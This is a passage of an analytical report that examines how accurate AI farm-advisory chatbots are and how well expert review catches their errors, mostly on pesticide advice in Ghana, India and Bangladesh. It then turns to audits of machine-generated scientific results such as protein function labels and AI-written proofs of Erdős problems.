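The way the developers chose the questions probably also raised the scores. GPT-4o mini, a small model, wrote more than 84,000 questions with answers from extension documents. After automatic filtering, people with production farming experience reviewed 951 pairs. The final set contains the 416, less than half, that received only "good" ratings. The other pairs may have had bad questions or bad answers, but excluding them removed the contested material. This version also leaves out seed choice, product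 choice and any decision that depends on data from a particular farm. A model that scores 95 percent knows agronomy, but the score is little evidence that it would recommend the right spray.

In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026), agronomists in Kenya and India rated several models' answers to 114 English questions on factual correctness and four other criteria. The ratings were very high, with no statistically significant differences between models. However, the team struggled to write non-trivial questions with one correct answer regardless of context. The right answer often depended on what had grown on the plot before, how much fertiliser the farmer had already applied and what the farmer could afford. A test limited to questions with one agreed answer will tend to miss these cases.

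### Pesticides and doses

*KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested models on Bengali questions about treating crops, based on Bangladeshi government publications. Software, rather than an agronomist, compared each answer with the official text and counted it as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched. Of the five general models, a Gemini 2.5 model did best, with 43.6 percent correct. It gave chemical advice that the text didn't support in another 15.9 percent of cases, and the remaining 40 percent or so count as omissions. Some of the unsupported chemicals may be legitimate alternatives from a different publication, so the 15.9 percent figure could overestimate the rate of false advice.

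Reza and colleagues then gave each model the passage that contained the answer. The Gemini model's rate of unsupported chemicals fell to 4.9 percent, and all six systems tested, including one the team had trained, had rates between 4 and 7 percent. Limiting software to approved sources therefore helps a lot but doesn't guarantee that it repeats them correctly. In practice, the software would also have to find the right passage. None of the five general models was among the strongest available in 2026, and a stronger one might do better.

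A low rate of false statements can also be misleading. A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, named unsupported chemicals in 1.7 percent of its unaided answers, but only 12.4 percent of those answers were correct. The rate of unsupported chemicals was low mostly because the model left out the chemicals a farmer would need.

In *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) separately measured omissions and contradictions in AI models' answers to questions from farmers in Bihar, India. The team works at Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat. Agronomists had corrected an answer to each question, and the team split these corrected answers into single facts, such as one fertiliser dose with its timing. Software then checked each model's answer for those facts.

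GPT-4o, a model from 2024, included only 28.5 percent of the experts' facts. About 65 percent of its own statements matched a fact on the experts' list. Some of the other 35 percent may be true, because the agronomist could have left out true facts. On 200 pesticide questions, the general models contradicted the experts about 6 times, or 3.2 percent. At most two answers gave more than double the recommended dose. A system trained on the experts' facts, with a second model rewriting its output for farmers, contradicted the experts about 3 times.

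An advisory service could report an error rate of 3 percent or 70 percent from similar tests, depending on whether it counts contradictions or missing facts. Contradictions are the better starting point for deciding whether to review pesticide plans, though a missing warning can do just as much damage.

Two hundred questions are also too few to justify skipping review. In the worked example for herbicide mixtures, review paid for itself at any error rate above 0.25 percent. If a service made no serious errors in 200 answers, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 0.25 percent would take about 1,200 answers with no serious errors.

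A test reported in April 2026 is closer to what a farmer would do. Leah Fronk, an educator at Penn State Extension, and her colleague Jim Ladlee asked eight chatbots ten questions about growing cucumbers, including which pesticides to use. Fronk rated the answers for accuracy and usefulness by comparing them with what she would have recommended. Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026) reports that the free version of Gemini and Grok 3 did relatively well, but some others gave results that could be harmful under local conditions. According to Vegetable Growers News' *AI takes root* (2026), the two concluded that chatbots are not yet reliable enough for choosing pesticides and application rates.

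This was an informal test with one grader and no published percentages. Grok 3 dates from early 2025, so some of the models were already old when the results came out. Fronk also helps improve Tilva, Penn State's own farm chatbot, which her article recommends. Her judgement on local pesticide use is worth taking seriously, but we can't estimate an error rate from it.

### Photographs of sick plants

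Software that diagnoses plant disease from photographs can be much less accurate in the field than in testing. In 2016, Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé trained a program on more than 54,000 photographs of leaves taken under controlled conditions. It correctly identified the crop and disease in over 99 percent of the photographs held back from the same collection. Accuracy fell to about 31 percent on photographs taken under different conditions. Photographs from one collection share lighting and backgrounds, and a program can learn to rely on those as well as on the symptoms.

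An AI tool with low accuracy in the field can still be more accurate than the available alternative. In 2020, Mrisho and colleagues compared PlantVillage Nuru, a phone app that recognises cassava diseases and mite damage, with people in East Africa. Nuru was right 65 percent of the time, extension officers 40 to 58 percent and farmers 18 to 31 percent. Examining six leaves per plant raised the app's accuracy in the field to between 74 and 88 percent. Checking Nuru's diagnoses would have required a cassava specialist rather than an extension officer with average skill at recognising these symptoms.

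These results are for older, specialised programs. General chatbots now accept photographs too, and Fronk and Ladlee consider identifying pests and diseases from them one of the most practical uses of chatbots today. Gauba, Pi and colleagues (2025) have built a harder test for such models from 116,231 conversations between growers and American extension experts. *MIRAGE* (2025) likewise scores answers against what an expert told the person asking. Tests of this kind should give a better idea of field performance than a tidy collection of leaf photographs. Even when the software identifies a disease correctly, though, it can recommend the wrong product for it.

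### Which errors a farmer could notice

Farmers are probably best at noticing advice that is wrong for the place or season. Durgude, in *Can AI Teach Farmers?*, asked four chatbots for a crop calendar and got sowing dates ranging from 1 March to 15 April, when the standard date was 30 March. Someone who has grown the crop for twenty years would question most of those dates, but a first-time grower might not.

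A farmer may also notice that the software hasn't asked for information its answer depends on. Reza and colleagues observe that farmers often leave out the crop, describe symptoms that fit many diseases, or ask for a dose without giving enough detail. A good adviser would ask for the missing details. If a chatbot gives a fertiliser dose without asking what is already on the field, the farmer has that information, but has to realise that the dose depends on it to notice the omission.

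False facts about chemicals are much harder to spot. One of the weed scientists, John Wallace, asked DeepSeek whether metribuzin would control pigweed that had become resistant to atrazine. Its answer was that metribuzin would work because it was a "key alternative mode of action". But the two herbicides act on the same process in the plant, so a weed that resists one may resist the other, depending on how its resistance works. A farmer who didn't know this might discover the error only when the pigweed survived.

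An answer that leaves out a warning doesn't look wrong. The scientists asked whether clethodim can control grasses in alfalfa, and all four bots correctly said yes. But each left out something important, such as that some grasses aren't susceptible or that clethodim can work less well when mixed with certain other products. None told the user to read the label, which gives these conditions.

A banned or unregistered product also looks like any other product in a list, as fomesafen did in Wu's plan. Digital Green's reviewers exclude any response that recommends a banned pesticide. *Pezego-HITL* (2026) describes a system in Ghana that checks draft advice against registered ingredients before an agronomist sees it.

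The errors a farmer is least likely to notice therefore mostly involve chemicals, where a mistake can do the most harm. Telling users to check answers themselves works better for advice about sowing dates than for advice about sprays.

### From a wrong answer to a lost crop

Agronomists don't always agree on what is wrong. At least two experts read each of 663 candidate questions for *AI-AgriBench*, and on 85 of them one reviewer chose "good" while another chose "not good". The published ratings cover only 829 of the 951 questions, so there may have been more disagreements. Singh and colleagues report agreement above 90 percent on doses and application rates, and less agreement on matters such as organic versus chemical treatment. Error rates for doses are therefore easier to trust than error rates for farm practice in general.

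Graders make mistakes too. Durgude calls DeepSeek's sowing date of 15 March the closest to the standard of 30 March, but Gemini's date of 1 April was only two days off.

Knowing which model wrote an answer can also sway a grader. Singh and colleagues avoided this in a separate comparison by showing four agronomists pairs of unlabelled answers to 308 questions. The agronomists preferred the specially trained model's answer 66 percent of the time. That is good evidence that the training helped, but a preference doesn't show whether either answer was safe or correct.

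Tests that use written questions also miss errors that occur before the model starts to answer. Many farmers ask by voice in their own language, and the service converts the speech to text and translates it into English. If this process garbles the question, even a perfect answer to the garbled version could be no use to the farmer. Collis and colleagues describe a Hindi speaker's "mushroom" that reached the system as "mosquitoes", and spellings of the word for paddy rice that software translated as "money".

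The results also go out of date quickly. Bill Curran, another of the weed scientists, often got a different answer when he asked a bot the same question again. A new model can change all the answers, so a service that relied on 1,200 graded answers would need to grade a new set after each major update.

Even a reliable error rate doesn't show how many crops are lost, because farmers don't follow all the advice they get. Collis and colleagues cite a survey of more than 800 users of farm chatbots in Kenya and Bihar. Half of those who hadn't applied the advice said they couldn't get or afford the supplies. Users were highly satisfied overall, but that doesn't show the advice was right, since Wu was also satisfied until July.

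The decision rule for expert review assumed that farmers always follow the advice. If only half of them do, reviewing advice on a herbicide mixture is worthwhile when the error rate is above about 0.44 percent, rather than 0.25 percent. Both thresholds are well below the 3.2 percent of pesticide questions on which Digital Green's general models contradicted the experts, though not every contradiction would kill a crop.

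## What experts change in farm advisory services

One of the most detailed records so far of what experts change in farm advice comes from Ghana. Extension officers there reviewed the advice on 135 pest reports in training sessions and changed its substance in 19 cases. Most of the changes concerned pesticide products and doses. The record can't show how many errors the officers missed. At FarmerChat, a much larger service, no expert checks the software's advice before farmers receive it.

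### One pest report in Ghana

*Pezego-HITL* (July 2026) describes the Ghanaian system, which researchers at the universities of Sheffield and Ghana built with a British company. One sample case is a maize field at Ejura, in the Ashanti region. The plants are in late vegetative growth and carry three fall armyworm larvae each, and rain is forecast within 24 hours.

The farmer sends a photograph and a report through a phone app. The software first searches a store of answers that officers approved for earlier reports. If one of them matches closely enough, the farmer gets that answer.

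If nothing matches, the software uses the report to query a database of regional pesticide rules. A small language model drafts advice from the results and is instructed to recommend only chemicals listed in them. In a separate step, the same model checks that each product is on Ghana's register, that the dose is safe for the growth stage, and that no regional ban applies, such as one protecting a water catchment. If the draft breaks a rule, this step returns an error code with instructions for a rewrite.

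A draft that passes goes to an extension officer who covers the farmer's area. The officer approves or edits it. The farmer then sees that an officer has verified the advice and can press a button to call that officer. The software stores the approved version for reuse and logs the edits, which help the developers improve the instructions and find gaps in the database.

The software should remove many errors before an officer sees the advice. On 1,240 simulated pest reports, answers from a language model alone followed every rule 62 percent of the time, and adding the database query and audit raised that to 89 percent. Another language model judged the answers, so the accuracy of these figures depends on its judgments.

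### Nineteen changed drafts

The officers approved 102 of the 135 drafts unchanged. Another 14 kept the same agronomic content, so officers presumably only reworded them. The researchers count all 116 as accepted (85.9 percent) and the remaining 19 as changed (14.1 percent). If the officers did reword those 14, they edited 33 drafts, or 24 percent.

Sixteen of the 19 substantive changes involved products or doses. Officers often added a brand that farmers can buy locally, such as Attack or Emastar, or a dilution rate, such as 30 to 40 ml per knapsack sprayer. In nine drafts they strengthened the safety advice, for example on protective clothing or how long to stay out of a sprayed field. In nine they added local advice on weeding or inspecting the crop, such as walking the field in a Z pattern. Some drafts needed more than one kind of change.

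Many of these edits look more like additions than corrections. Adding a brand name helps farmers who may not find the product in a shop by its active ingredient alone, but a draft without one isn't false. A missing dilution rate is more serious because the farmer has to guess it.

The edits changed an average of 38.3 percent of the words in these 19 drafts. That percentage is a reasonable measure of how much the experts rewrote, but it doesn't reliably show how dangerous the errors were. Correcting 300 ml to 30 ml changes one word, while adding a paragraph on how to walk the field changes dozens.

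The 14.1 percent measures how often officers edited answers, not how many of the errors they caught. The researchers used the officers' own decisions as the reference standard, so any error an officer approved counts as a correct answer.

The same log of 19 changes could result from different catch rates. If 40 drafts were wrong and the officers noticed and corrected 19 of them, the catch rate would be 48 percent. If only 10 were wrong, and the officers corrected all 10 and added brand names to nine sound drafts, it would be 100 percent.

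Officers in a training session have time set aside for reviewing, so they may be more careful than on a busy day in April. They may also be reluctant to overrule a tool while the people who built it are teaching them to use it.

In a survey of the 30 officers in the pilot, 14 agreed that they had noticed the AI making a mistake or giving incorrect advice, and 9 disagreed. The researchers describe this as mistakes in "nearly half of the cases", but the question was whether an officer had ever noticed a mistake, so the figure refers to nearly half of the officers. The nine who disagreed may have seen only good drafts or missed the bad ones.

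Of 36 farmers who answered a separate survey, 34 said they trusted the advice more when they knew an officer had checked the report. This makes it more important that officers catch bad plans, because knowing about the check raises a farmer's trust in a bad plan as much as in a good one.

The researchers also tested their software judge against the officers. It flagged 16 of the 19 drafts the officers had changed and wrongly flagged two of the 116 they had accepted. It therefore agreed with the officers on 130 of the 135 drafts (16 + 114), or 96.3 percent. The paper reports 91.9 percent, which would mean 11 disagreements instead of five.

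The paper's kappa of 0.77 is also wrong. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. Given how often the judge and the officers each objected to a draft, chance alone would produce 76.3 percent agreement, so kappa is (0.963 − 0.763)/(1 − 0.763), or about 0.84. These errors are probably oversights, since they make the judge look worse than it was.

Even when calculated correctly, the judge's rate of finding changed drafts is based on only 19 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 97 percent. The rate also measures agreement with the officers, so it doesn't account for errors that both the judge and the officers missed.

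### Stored answers

A stored answer reaches the next farmer without a fresh review. To decide whether a new report is close enough to an old one, the software calculates a similarity score:

*s* = 0.6 · structural + 0.4 · semantic

The similarity score *s* has a structural part, which measures how well the locations match, and a semantic part, which measures how similar the two descriptions of the damage are. If the crop, pest or growth stage differs, *s* is zero. The farmer gets the stored answer if *s* is at least 0.83.

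When the locations match perfectly, the semantic part needs to be only 0.575 for the score to reach 0.83 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.575). Two reports from the same place can therefore share an answer even if their descriptions of the damage are only moderately alike. Requiring the same crop, pest and growth stage is a sensible safeguard that would stop the software from reusing a soybean plan for sesame. But the score does not include weather. An officer could approve a spray plan for Ejura in a dry week, and the software could send it to another farmer there the day before heavy rain, which can wash the product off the leaves.

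In the simulation, 739 of the 1,240 reports (59.6 percent) got a stored answer. *Pezego-HITL* isn't entirely consistent about whether officers review these answers. It says that a matching answer goes straight to the farmer, but also that the store reduces how much officers have to edit.

The judge found that 94 percent of all answers in the simulation followed every rule, which leaves about 74 that didn't. If fresh drafts followed every rule 89 percent of the time, as the same pipeline's answers did without the store, about 55 of the 74 were fresh drafts. In a live service, an officer would see those drafts, but the other 19 or so would be stored answers that no officer would look at again.

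Reuse is still a good idea because it lets one review serve many farmers. A service could therefore have two officers read an answer before storing it. The second reader would be worthwhile because if a single officer misses a wrong dose, every later farmer with a matching report gets that dose. Registrations also change, so it would make sense to check a stored plan against the current register at every reuse. This takes a database query and no expert time.

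### Experts who write the material

Digital Green's experts review answers before a farmer asks for advice. Singh and colleagues describe how four reviewers with 5 to 10 years' experience read a model's responses to real farmers' questions, mark what is wrong or missing, and rewrite the answers. They add details such as locally approved pesticide formulations and planting dates for Bihar, and exclude answers that leave out required safety instructions.

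Reviewers prioritize common questions, because about a fifth of question types make up 70 percent of the volume, along with unusual questions and those on which the model has low confidence. Two reviewers independently score 20 percent of the answers, and a senior agronomist settles any disagreement of more than one point on a five-point scale. Another 10 percent of the queue repeats answers that the reviewers have already scored, which shows whether their standards are drifting. This is much better quality control than the officers' single readings in Ghana.

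The team trained models on the resulting 11,966 corrected answers, or 110,723 single facts. After training, GPT-4o Mini included 50 percent of the experts' facts, up from 26 percent. The share of its own statements that matched the experts' list fell from 64 to 53 percent, partly because its answers contained more statements. Nobody had approved the trained model's answers, although the experts had approved the material used to train it.

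*Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024) describes the live service as it stood in 2024, when it drew on documents instead of a specially trained model. Experts had vetted the documents, which included a list of products banned in Kenya. The software found relevant passages and wrote a reply in about nine seconds, so no agronomist read it first. It answered about 75 percent of questions. The rest usually went unanswered because the documents didn't cover them. Staff read the conversation logs afterwards and used them to improve later replies.

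Software also checked more than 1,000 replies against the passages they were based on. Nearly 80 percent scored high for faithfulness, meaning their statements matched the passages, and about 10 percent scored low. A faithful reply can still be bad advice if it is based on a passage about a different disease. A low score is more worrying, because the reply contains claims that the vetted documents don't support, and the farmer has already read it.

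According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Digital Green originally offered the service to farmers in India through more than 5,000 government extension agents in five states. An agent who knows the village can decline to pass on a doubtful answer. By the time Rural 21 published *Testing AI advisory services*, more than a million farmers were using the app.

The Better India's *A Farmer's Mango Saplings Were Dying* reports that agronomists validate the app's advice and that a farmer in Varanasi received a fungicide recommendation within seconds of uploading a photograph. Both can be true only if the agronomists validate the source material or a sample of replies. A farmer who reads that agronomists validate the advice could easily think an agronomist had checked the advice he received.

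Vetted source material can lose information when software processes it. In *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (Reza, Maria and Nimi, 2026), a language model condensed 284 official Bangladeshi publications into 2,882 entries for a Bengali knowledge base. A second model compared every entry with its source and sent back 283 (9.8 percent), which the first model rewrote until they passed.

Three agricultural specialists then independently read a sample of 200 entries. They looked for problems the software wasn't designed to catch, such as an omitted dose or waiting period, or a term that isn't proper technical Bengali. They found 12 (6 percent) of the entries inadequate, and the team corrected those by hand.

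If the sample is representative, about 160 of the other 2,682 entries have similar flaws, with a plausible range of roughly 90 to 270. Correcting 12 entries made little difference to the whole collection, so the audit was more useful for estimating how common flaws are. A 6 percent rate might justify having specialists read every entry about pesticides. They could finish that job, unlike reading every answer, and each correction would improve all later answers that draw on the entry.

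### Sending the question to a person

A related project in Bangladesh keeps some questions from reaching the language model. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bengali service that checks each question against a list of high-risk patterns before searching for an answer. A farmer who asks how to apply paraquat, a highly poisonous weedkiller, gets a safety notice and a link to the national farm call centre on 16123. The service refers questions about poisoning or self-harm to the emergency number.

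Software that escalates questions by topic has to recognise the topic, and farmers often type Bengali in Latin letters and spell chemical names by ear. The team wrote 85 high-risk requests with such spellings or indirect wording. A filter that used only formal spellings stopped one of them. When the software first converted the wording to standard terms, it stopped all 85 and let through all 15 harmless questions. Farmers will probably use spellings that the team didn't think of.

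The service also prompts farmers for missing information. Of 200 treatment questions from farmers, 30 didn't name the crop, and the software prompted for it every time. If a farmer asks about potatoes but sends a photograph of rice, it withholds chemical advice until the farmer says which crop they mean.

Most pesticide questions never reach the call centre. The model drafts a reply, and a separate program deletes any dose that the official guidance doesn't support. The team tested this program by inserting 118 wrong doses into 38 verified answers. It removed 114 of them (97 percent) and rejected none of the 38 unaltered answers. With so few unaltered answers, the true rate at which it rejects correct answers could still be as high as 8 percent.

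These are catch and overcorrection rates, which the Ghanaian log can't provide, but they describe a program that compares numbers with a list. The program doesn't check the rest of the advice, so it could miss an unsuitable product recommended without a dose.

Nobody has run this kind of test on what happens after a farmer is referred to a person. Reza, Maria and colleagues haven't measured the effect on farmers' decisions, their crops or the extension service's workload. A farmer who gets a phone number instead of an answer might call it, or he might go to the nearest shop instead.

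### Plant doctors with a chatbot

CABI, an international non-profit, gives its chatbot to experts. It runs a programme of plant clinics, where farmers bring crop problems to extension officers whom it has trained as "plant doctors". The PlantwisePlus Blog describes trials of a prototype that answers from CABI's advisory material on bananas, tomatoes and rice. About 80 people, including plant doctors and pesticide dealers, tried it at workshops in Kenya and India in late 2024, and plant doctors then helped test it at two clinics in Kenya.

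In this arrangement, the plant doctor can examine the plant, ask what the farmer has already sprayed, and ignore the chatbot if its answer doesn't fit. The farmer doesn't have to wait for a separate review. India's pest surveillance system similarly sends alerts to extension workers, more than 10,000 of them according to IANS's *AI booster for agriculture* (2026).

Experts are probably best placed between the AI and the farmer, as plant doctors are in CABI's trials, but the trials are weak evidence that this works. The blog reports positive feedback, but not how many answers were wrong or how many of those the plant doctors rejected. A plant doctor with a queue of farmers may also accept a fluent suggestion too readily. And the arrangement helps only farmers who can get to a clinic.

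### Too few officers

The strongest objection to expert review of AI farm advice is that there aren't enough experts. If an officer can't look at a question for a week, requiring review may leave the farmer with no advice, and unchecked advice that is right 95 percent of the time could be much better than none.

Farm advisory officers are in short supply. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues cite a recommended ratio of one officer to 400 farmers in Kenya, but estimates of the actual ratio range from one per 1,000 to one per 5,000. The 30 officers in Ghana supported an average of 1,481 farmers each, though caseloads varied widely and a few very large ones probably raised the average.

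FarmerChat's usage indicates roughly how much reviewing this would require. Its 8,805 users in Kenya sent about 225,500 questions in roughly a year, or about 26 each. The table assumes that every farmer asks that often, an officer works 260 days a year, and each review takes three minutes.

| Farmers per officer | Questions per working day | Hours a day to review all of them | Hours a day to review one in ten |
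|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 39 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,481 | 146 | 7.3 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 492 | 24.6 | 2.5 |

At Ghana's average number of farmers per officer, reviewing every answer would take almost the whole working day, and at one officer per 5,000 farmers it would be impossible. The objection therefore holds against any rule that an expert must check everything, but it is much weaker against a rule that covers only the most dangerous advice. Checking that advice might take an officer less than an hour a day in most of these cases.

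The figures are rough. Early users are probably keener than the average farmer, so the table is likely to overstate the workload. But questions about pests cluster in the growing season, and the busiest days will bring far more of them than the average day. A service could reduce the workload by reusing approved answers, as in Ghana.

The objection is also about speed. Before they had the app, 25 of the 30 Ghanaian officers said that they usually gave a pest recommendation within 24 hours. But they could describe only the farmers who had managed to reach them, and the 36 farmers in the survey reported worse service. Of these, 14 had usually got a recommendation the same day and 12 within two days, while the other 10 had waited longer or never got one.

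*Pezego-HITL* reports that using stored answers cut the time within which the software produces 95 percent of its replies from 28.6 to 12.9 seconds. These times come from simulated reports and exclude the time an officer takes to open, read and approve the draft, so they can't show whether farmers get reviewed advice any sooner than before.

Whether a day's delay matters depends on the problem. Armyworm can do a lot of damage in a few days, but weed treatment can usually wait a day. In the earlier herbicide example, review remained worthwhile even when delay made it many times more expensive. A service can reduce the harm from delay by sending harmless advice at once and holding only chemical recommendations for review. When a farmer hasn't named the crop, KrishokTech similarly shows non-chemical guidance while it waits for the answer.

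What farmers do without advice also matters. When pests attacked, two thirds of the Ghanaian farmers (24 of 36) had bought sprays from a local shop without advice, and 22 had asked neighbours. For them, the alternative to an unchecked chatbot is a spray that nobody has recommended for their field. The chatbot's plan could easily be an improvement, although nobody has measured how often the farmers' own choices are wrong.

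Others use the chatbot instead of an expert. A lead farmer in Meru, Kenya, told Digital Green's researchers that she had asked it about her cow's lumpy skin disease and saved the vet's fee. She could have consulted a vet, so the argument that experts are scarce doesn't apply to her. It doesn't apply to Wu either, since Anhui had a free hotline.

### Harvests

Field trials could show whether unchecked AI advice is better than no advice, but so far the best trials have tested other kinds of service. American Institutes for Research's *Impact Evaluation of Plantwise, Kenya* describes a randomised trial of CABI's plant clinics that followed 2,800 farmers in 13 counties from 2014 to 2018. FarmBiz Africa reports that yields and crop income improved in the areas around clinics and that farmers used less pesticide. This is good evidence for advice given by trained people without AI.

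Simple digital advice can work too. The Devex opinion piece *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive* cites more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries and a meta-analysis that found higher yields overall, though some early services had little effect. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues cite a Kenyan service whose text-message reminders raised sugarcane yields by 8 percent and cost two US cents each.

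Services like these mostly send material that people have prepared beforehand. An expert who approves one message can reach thousands of farmers with it, so a shortage of officers doesn't force a service to send unchecked advice. But a standard message can't answer a farmer's particular question, and answering such questions is the main attraction of a chatbot.

For the AI services, the evidence is mostly opinion. The Ghanaian officers estimated how much crop loss a farmer could avoid by using the app with verified advice. Four of them said less than 5 percent and five said more than half, so the estimates are evidently guesses. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 users in Kenya, but a survey of users alone can't show what they would have harvested without the app.

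Two randomised trials listed in the AEA RCT Registry should provide better evidence on FarmerChat. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* sets out a plan to measure FarmerChat's effect on yields and household income in 600 Kenyan villages. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages and runs until the end of 2027.

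Higher yields in these trials would support offering the chatbot where farmers can't reach an officer. They wouldn't rule out rare disasters, because if one farmer in 500 lost a whole crop, the average yield would fall by only 0.2 percent. They also wouldn't show how much an expert's check adds. To measure that, a trial would need another group of villages with the same chatbot, where an officer reads the spray advice before the farmer does.

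## What experts find when they audit machine-made scientific results

Specialists who check machine-made scientific claims one by one have often rejected more than they accepted. They judged 54 percent of one program's labels for bacterial proteins to be wrong, and found flaws in 137 of 200 proofs that Google's Gemini wrote for supposedly open mathematics problems. Some of the correct claims were still of little use because someone had already published them or they answered the wrong question.

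A scientific discovery can fail in three ways. It can be false, true but already known, or true but an answer to a different question from the one asked. Being already known is not a flaw in farm advice, because a farmer is usually better off with a spray that agronomists have recommended for twenty years than with one nobody has tried.

Each kind of fault takes different knowledge to find. A mathematician can spot a false step by following the argument closely, but that won't reveal that someone proved the theorem decades ago. Only a mathematician who knows what the person posing the problem meant can see that a valid proof solves a different problem.

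### Labels for 453 proteins

The most thorough of these audits concerns *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. The precise function of about a quarter of its proteins is still unknown. In a 2023 paper in Nature Communications, Kim and colleagues trained a program called DeepECTransformer on millions of enzymes from UniProt, the most widely used protein database, and had it label 453 of the unknown proteins. Each label was an EC number, a four-part code that runs from the general type of reaction to the exact substance an enzyme works on. The team tested three of the labels in the laboratory and reported that all were correct.

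In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) checked all 453 labels against the literature and several databases. They looked for published evidence of a different function. They also asked whether *E. coli* already has another protein that does the job, and whether the reaction happens in the bacterium at all.

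| Verdict | Labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 | 30% |
| Right, but less precise than the UniProt entry | 27 | 6% |
| Right, with support in publications that UniProt had missed | 3 | 1% |
| Uncertain | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong, confused with a related protein | 42 | 9% |
| Wrong, other published evidence against it | 77 | 17% |
| Wrong, same label repeated on many proteins | 126 | 28% |

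The program gave 166 correct labels, but biologists could have found the information in 163 of them in UniProt. UniProt listed the identical EC number for 121 proteins, and 87 percent of these entries were already in the version Kim's team had used for training. The specialists had to research the remaining 290 labels individually and could confirm only three.

The error rate depends on which labels count as errors. Published evidence contradicts 119 labels, or 26 percent. Including the 126 repeated labels raises the rate to 54 percent, and if all the uncertain labels are also wrong, it is 63 percent.

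The evidence that the repeated labels are wrong is a little less direct, but the examples are persuasive. The program labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of signalling enzyme. None of them resembles a known histidine kinase, and experiments have shown that eight do something else, such as transporting iron. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues think the program defaulted to labels that were frequent in its training data when it had no useful information. They also measured which parts of each protein had influenced its label. A few positions stood out when the label was right, often the ones that carry out the reaction, but hardly any did when it was wrong.

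Other mistakes were easy to recognise for anyone who knew the bacterium. The program labelled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a substance *E. coli* doesn't produce. It assigned another the function of an enzyme called QueD. But *E. coli* mutants without a working QueD can't carry out that reaction, so the second protein evidently doesn't do it.

Older methods aren't reliable either. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard genome-labelling software mislabels up to 80 percent of the proteins in some families. Their audit is strong evidence that biologists shouldn't trust these 453 labels unchecked, but it doesn't show that the new program is worse than the older methods.

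### How a specialist recognised the YciO error

The audit began with one of the three labels that had passed a laboratory test. DeepECTransformer had labeled a protein called YciO as having the same function as TsaC, an enzyme that starts making a chemical modification found on transfer RNA, one of the molecules cells use to build proteins. Thomas (2025) recounts in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* that de Crécy-Lagard had studied YciO more than a decade earlier and knew the label was wrong.

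She knew this from experiments on living cells. *E. coli* can't survive without TsaC, even when researchers make it produce extra YciO. If the two proteins did the same job, the extra YciO should have kept the cells alive.

Kim's team had tested purified YciO in a test tube and found that it made the same product as TsaC. That result may well be right, but YciO was about 20,000 times slower, at 0.14 nanomolar per minute compared with 2.8 micromolar per minute for TsaC at the same enzyme concentration and under similar conditions. A specialist would take such a low rate as a sign that YciO's real function is something else. The two proteins probably descend from a common ancestor, and YciO may have kept a little of that ancestor's activity.

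The working parts of the two proteins are very similar, so a biologist who compared only those would probably have agreed with the program. But YciO has a positively charged patch on its surface that TsaC lacks, and its gene often sits beside one that helps to process ribosomal RNA. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues therefore suspect that YciO has a role in that process, though nobody has established what it does.

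The third fault is using a true result to answer a different question. The test-tube experiment showed that YciO *can* carry out the reaction, but the question was whether it does so in the cell. Of the three labels that Kim's team had confirmed in the laboratory, the auditors accepted one, called one uncertain and rejected the one for YciO.

Three tests were also far too few to show how often the labels were wrong. Thomas reports that Kim's team chose the three proteins at random. Even if all three labels had been right, the error rate among the 453 could have been as high as 63 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

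### Open problems that weren't open

In mathematics, the most common problem has been that someone else had already published the result. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems in scattered papers, and Thomas Bloom keeps an online index of them. At the end of October 2025, the index listed 685 of 1,105 problems as open.

That month, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. "Open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil's post soon disappeared. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) more accurately lists the ten problems under previously published solutions that the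 model located. This literature search was useful because mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe a more systematic test in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's index listed as open. Software discarded the answers that looked wrong, and human experts then graded the rest. The experts reached a definite verdict on 200 answers and found another 12 ambiguous.

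| Experts' verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Flawed proof | 137 |
| Valid proof that doesn't answer the intended problem | 50 |
| Answers the intended problem, but a solution was already in the literature | 8 |
| Answers the intended problem and seems to be new | 5 |

A grader who checked only the logic would have passed 63 answers, about four in five of which answered the wrong question. This can happen when a problem is loosely worded. For example, someone might ask for a set of numbers with a certain property and forget to exclude the empty set. A program could then return the empty set, which is a correct but trivial answer.

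Feng and colleagues found that searching the literature was one of the hardest parts of the work, because a solution may appear under another name or as a remark in a paper about something else. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without indicating its source. A week after first posting their results, they reclassified one of the apparently new solutions as a rediscovery. That left five that still appeared new, though the number could fall again.

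A proof that a computer has checked line by line may still not be new. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős Problem 397, and another program translated the proof into a form that software could verify. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the problem had appeared in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

These figures cover only the answers the software let through. Nobody graded the rest of the 700, so some correct solutions may be among them. The results also don't show how Gemini would do on problems mathematicians are actively working on. Feng and colleagues think most of the problems were still listed as open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

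### Referee reports on AI proofs

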